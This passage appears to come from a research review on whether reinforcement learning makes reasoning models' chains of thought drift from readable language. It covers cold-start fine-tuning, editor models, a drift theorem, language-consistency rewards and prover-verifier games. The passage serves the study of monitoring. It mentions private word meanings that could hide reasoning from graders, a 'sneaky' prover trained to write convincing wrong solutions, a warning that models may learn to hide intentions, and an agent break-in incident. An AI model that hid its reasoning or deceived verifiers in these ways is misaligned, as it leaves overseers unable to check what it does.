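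We can learn little about grammar from this method because the instruction-givers could choose only from 500 human-written sentences. The method also doesn't carry over directly to reasoning models. Training a reasoning model on mathematics, code and science might make private meanings less useful, because the same words serve many purposes. But the same model writes and reads all of its reasoning, so it could use a private meaning consistently across every subject. The proof also requires tasks that place conflicting demands on the reader, which ordinary training mixtures may not include.

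### Starting from readable reasoning

Before applying reinforcement learning to R1, DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning on readable reasoning, a step often called a cold start. This changes which texts the model samples, and therefore which texts the reward can reinforce. Suppose a base model solves a problem in clear English 10% of the time and in a jumble of notes 20% of the time. If training removed only the failures, two thirds of the remaining solutions would be jumbled. If fine-tuning on clear solutions first changed the two rates to 29% and 1%, 97% of the remaining solutions would be in clear English.

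A cold start, which is supervised fine-tuning on good examples before reinforcement learning, can protect both grammar and meaning because the examples use proper sentences and give words their ordinary senses. Later updates can undo this protection, as they undid the gains from seeded iterated learning when Lu and colleagues stopped using it. A KL penalty can extend the protection because it discourages the model from drifting away from a frozen model, which is often the one produced by the supervised fine-tuning.

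Comparing DeepSeek's own models does not isolate the effect of a cold start, because R1 was also rewarded for keeping to one language. In a better-controlled comparison by Mule and colleagues, a cold start prevented incoherent reasoning but not always superficial reasoning. The quality of the examples also matters. The safety training that seems to have made o3's reasoning more repetitive also included supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought.

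### Editing the reasoning during training

Some newer methods act on the reasoning text throughout reinforcement learning. Some of these reward the model for keeping to one language or for writing solutions that another model can check. *CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second language model to edit the reasoning. At each step, the model in training writes several solutions to a problem, and *CLORE* keeps the correct ones. The editor, a model with 4 billion parameters, deletes repetition, illegible or irrelevant passages, and anything after the point where the model has found the solution. If the edited text still has the right answer, *CLORE* pairs it with the original and adds a loss meant to make the model prefer the edited version.

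They tested this editing on two models with 7 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics problems. Adding it to GRPO shortened the solutions of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by about 20% and those of Qwen2.5-Math by about 38%. Average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 52.3% for the first model and from 43.8% to 45.7% for the second. GRPO alone made Qwen2.5-Math's reasoning more repetitive than before training, and the editing reduced the repetition. Several commercial language models used as judges also flagged less text as illegible.

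The preference loss may not have produced these changes. Its formula, as printed, favours the original text over the edited one, though this may be a misprint. But when Wu and colleagues removed this loss, the solutions became even shorter, and when they gave it more weight, the solutions stayed longer. We would expect the opposite if the loss favoured the edited texts. The printed formula for the policy gradient also appears to use the edited texts, so the policy gradient may have caused most of the shortening.

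The method is best suited to degenerate text, which an editor can delete without understanding it. It should be much weaker against words whose meaning has shifted. An editor could remove "marinade vantage" from a solution, but it would probably leave a grammatical sentence in which "watchers" means the people grading a test. The editor also can't turn private shorthand into English, because it almost never adds words.

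The check on the edited text is also limited, because it only compares the final answer, which the editor leaves in place, with the correct one. If the editor deletes a strange passage that contained a necessary step, the edited text still passes. Accuracy held up on average, so the editor can't have done this often enough to cause serious harm on these problems. The result is less informative about models like o3, whose odd words may contribute to their reasoning.

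## Does keeping the text readable cost task performance?

Developers have a good reason to keep a model's chain of thought readable, because people and monitoring programs read it to check what the model is doing. But developers also compete on benchmark scores, and they will be tempted to drop whatever keeps the chain of thought readable if it lowers those scores. Sullivan and Koller argue that this trade-off is unavoidable, and that developers must accept more and more drift if RLVR is to keep improving the most capable models. This worries them, partly because of incidents such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

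### What a cap on drift costs in theory

Their argument rests on a third theorem, which concerns the highest expected reward a model can earn if its drift must stay below some cap. *Theorem 3* states that for every cap ε there is a higher cap δ that allows a higher reward:

max J(π) with LD(π) ≤ δ > max J(π) with LD(π) ≤ ε,

where J is the expected reward and LD is their measure of drift, the KL divergence from human language to the model.

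The proof starts from a model π* that always gives the answer most likely to be correct. π* never gives the other answers that people sometimes give, so its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of π* into the best model under the cap ε produces a model that gets a higher reward than any permitted model, so its drift must be above ε. Its drift is still finite, because the mixture gives every text some probability, and this finite value serves as δ.

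The proof is sound, but the infinite drift comes from the answers, not the wording. Suppose people work out the value of two hats and a ball by writing "Two hats at 3 points make 6, the ball adds 1", then mistakenly give the total as "8" one time in ten. A bot that writes the same sentence but always ends with "7" has infinite drift by this definition, even though its English is identical to theirs.

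We can also calculate how much drift a given level of success requires. If a question has one right answer, which people reach with probability h, then a model that reaches it with probability r has a drift of at least

h log(h/r) + (1 − h) log[(1 − h)/(1 − r)].

A model reaches this minimum by raising the probability of every correct text by one factor and lowering the probability of every incorrect text by another. Its correct texts then have the same distribution as correct texts written by people.

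| Model's chance of the right answer | Least drift if people succeed half the time | Least drift if people succeed once in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 99.9999% | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

A drift of 4.6 is about the same as that of the model in the earlier example that wrote gibberish 99% of the time, so the measure can't distinguish a model that has become much better than people at a task from one that has stopped making sense. If we measured drift only in the wording of correct solutions, the models in this table would have none, even at 100%. Theorem 3 therefore does not show that legibility has to suffer.

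Sullivan and Koller concede that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but maintain that this "still undeniably constitutes language drift". Their example is a hypothetical task that people struggle to solve, where human texts mostly contain wrong reasoning followed by a wrong answer. A model that kept this reasoning but gave the right answers would be drawing correct conclusions from incorrect arguments, so they argue that its words must have changed meaning.

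This is a fair objection to the models in the right-hand column, which might only be copying people's lucky guesses. But although hard tasks may well require new reasoning, that doesn't mean they require new language. A model could write a correct argument in plain English, and the measure would count it as drift because people rarely write such arguments. Many people could still follow it, just as they can follow a proof they could never have found.

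Sullivan and Koller also say that they have not established how steeply the attainable reward rises with drift, and that some tasks may need very little drift. They plan to test Theorem 3 in an experiment but have not yet done so, so evidence that keeping the text readable lowers task performance in practice has to come from other work.

### Keeping a model to one language

DeepSeek suspected from the start that human ways of reasoning might hold a model back. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this is why the company skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero. The language-consistency reward that it later gave R1 is

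R = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought).

The program adds this to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a model that switches language for a tenth of its words loses 0.1. Switching that much then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. Without the extra reward, any improvement in that chance would be enough, so in principle the extra reward discourages some switches that would have helped a little.

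To test how the language reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from R1, with and without it. The reward kept language consistency stable during training, whereas the model trained without it increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning. The model trained with the reward scored about the same on a mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer the more readable text.

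Sullivan and Koller cite this result in support of their theorem, but the evidence is weak. The loss was slight and appeared on one of two benchmarks. The reward also depends only on which language each word belongs to, so "marinade vantage illusions" would receive the full reward for English. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about how much performance a model loses by staying in one language, but little about whether it would lose more if its text also had to make sense.

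Li and colleagues measured a larger loss when they gave QwQ-32B-Preview mathematics problems in Chinese and prevented it from writing any English words in its response. Its accuracy on 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017).

On fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same restriction made the model more accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contained such questions mostly in Chinese, so switching to English made its answers worse. They also trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activations whether a switch at a given point would help. Using these predictions to block some switches and force others raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the 500 problems and 2.9 points on the examination questions. These gains varied a lot between repetitions, but they fit the idea that some switches help the model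 and others hurt it.

A developer who trained a model to use one language would probably lose less than the 5.6 points. QwQ had learned to reason with both languages available, and Li and colleagues restricted it to one without letting it adapt. They acknowledge that such a hard restriction may itself lower performance.

### Writing for a weaker reader

The largest reported loss of performance comes from an experiment on legibility. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model, which had already learned from human-written solutions, on grade-school mathematics. They first rewarded it only for correct answers, with a small KL penalty. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training much of its text was unintelligible even though the answers were still correct.

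In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Some of this may be because the highly optimised solutions were longer but the time limit was the same. The contractors had the most trouble with problems that the model could not solve reliably, where a monitor would be most useful.

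To keep the solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
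3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data, and another round begins.

After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those the model wrote before reinforcement learning. But the prover's accuracy improved only half as much as it did when training rewarded correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as about 60% for the prover and 80% for training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

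The design of the reward may explain some of the gap. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem. If V′ is positive, a helpful solution earns V′ when it is correct and −V′ when it is wrong. If V′ is zero or negative, the solution earns −1 whether or not it is correct. An incorrect solution with a V′ of 0.3 therefore loses 0.3 points, while a correct one that is slightly less convincing than average loses a whole point. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness ahead of correctness because training went worse when they did the opposite. The sneaky role may also have hurt the prover, because the same network had to learn to give wrong answers.

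Kirchner and colleagues say their estimate may be too pessimistic because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggest letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn the result into a clear solution.

Kim and Lee tried this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained a solver only to answer correctly, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answers.

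| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both, as in Kirchner and colleagues' game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The comparison with the single model is not entirely fair, because that model could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of the tax. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, but they noticed that the text became shorter and more structured.

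A translator helps readers check whether an answer is right, but it is much less useful for finding out what the model was trying to do. The solver's own reasoning can still drift from natural language, and the translator may replace it with a different argument for the same answer. However, Kirchner and colleagues see an advantage in leaving the original reasoning alone, because they warn that training a chain of thought directly could make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

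### When readable text costs nothing

Some constraints on wording have raised task scores. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, the extra rewards for better English also improved the German. Elastic Reset later preserved the English with almost no loss in German quality.

Mixing languages does not always help either. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, collected about 7,000 chains of thought from 15 models answering questions in 18 languages. They measured how often each model switched languages from one word to the next. More frequent switching had no significant effect on accuracy after they controlled for differences between models, languages and questions.

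They then fine-tuned three models in 120 different ways and analysed 80,532 responses from the original and fine-tuned versions. This time, dense switching was associated with slightly more wrong answers. Responses that reasoned mainly in English were more often correct than those that reasoned mainly in the language of the question. The difference was 0.43 in log-odds, equivalent to the gap between a 50% and about a 61% chance of being correct. Among responses that mixed languages, those that used foreign words with the right meaning were also more often correct.

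These are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if a developer stopped a model from switching. A model may switch more when it is struggling, and statistical adjustment for difficulty is unlikely to account for this completely. In contrast to the other results, responses in which the switches read more naturally were slightly less accurate. However, a language model assigned the naturalness scores, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.45) with existing scores on another dataset.

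Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence. When Lin and Jurgens trained the models to translate ordinary sentences into English, the models switched languages less densely and used foreign words more accurately. Their accuracy on reasoning questions also rose by 1.7 percentage points in the languages with the least training data. The training also taught the models about the languages, so we can't credit the whole gain to tidier reasoning.

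### What the cost depends on

These results are easier to reconcile if the loss in performance depends on how well the model can already do the task in the required wording. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time when it mixes languages and 25% of the time in Chinese alone. Banning English immediately lowers its success rate by five percentage points. But training that rewards correct solutions in Chinese has many successes to reinforce, and both success rates might eventually approach 100%. If the model solves the problem in Chinese only once in a million attempts, training has almost no successes to reinforce, and the loss could be permanent. The same reasoning applies to a choice between plain English and private shorthand.

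Studies of reasoning in other languages mostly fit this account. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that forcing models to reason in Yoruba, a language with little training data, lowered their accuracy substantially. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), a language-consistency reward also reduced accuracy most in such languages. Yet starting each response with a fixed prefix in the requested language reduced accuracy only slightly, and it kept the reasoning in that language in every case except Swahili.

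Making a model reason in the user's language can lower its accuracy, but training seems to reduce the loss. *LANG* (2026) reports that prompting a small model to do this raised its language consistency from 23.3% to 85.1% but lowered its accuracy by 11.3%. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) instead rewarded models during training for reasoning in the language of the question, which they did in 94.9% of their responses. They were still less accurate than models trained to reason in English, but the gap was smaller than in earlier work without such training. The reward worked only if the starting model sometimes used the required language. *Think Natively* (2025) reports gains in both consistency and accuracy, but it combined a strict language reward with another that aligned reasoning across languages. The gain in accuracy may have come from the second reward.

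The effect of readability on performance also depends on which model reads the text. The second model in Lee and colleagues' game had learned ordinary English before the game, so clearer English could help it write better German. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard for people to read. With a verifier ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable and the prover was both inaccurate and hard to follow. Among verifiers about 60 to 1,000 times smaller than the prover, size made little difference to how training went. A reasoning model reads its own text and starts with a good knowledge of ordinary language, so keeping the text readable may lower performance only a little early in training. The loss could grow later, as the model gets better at using its own peculiar style.

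The effect of task difficulty on this loss in performance is less clear. Every grade-school problem in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment has a correct solution in a few plain sentences, so the legibility tax must come from how they trained the model rather than from a shortage of readable solutions. On harder problems, a readable solution may be much longer than a terse one, and a model with a length limit would have to leave out steps or checks to make room for full sentences. For some problems, a model may be able to find an answer but no argument that people could follow. None of these experiments tested a leading model on problems that people can't solve, which is the case Sullivan and Koller warn about.
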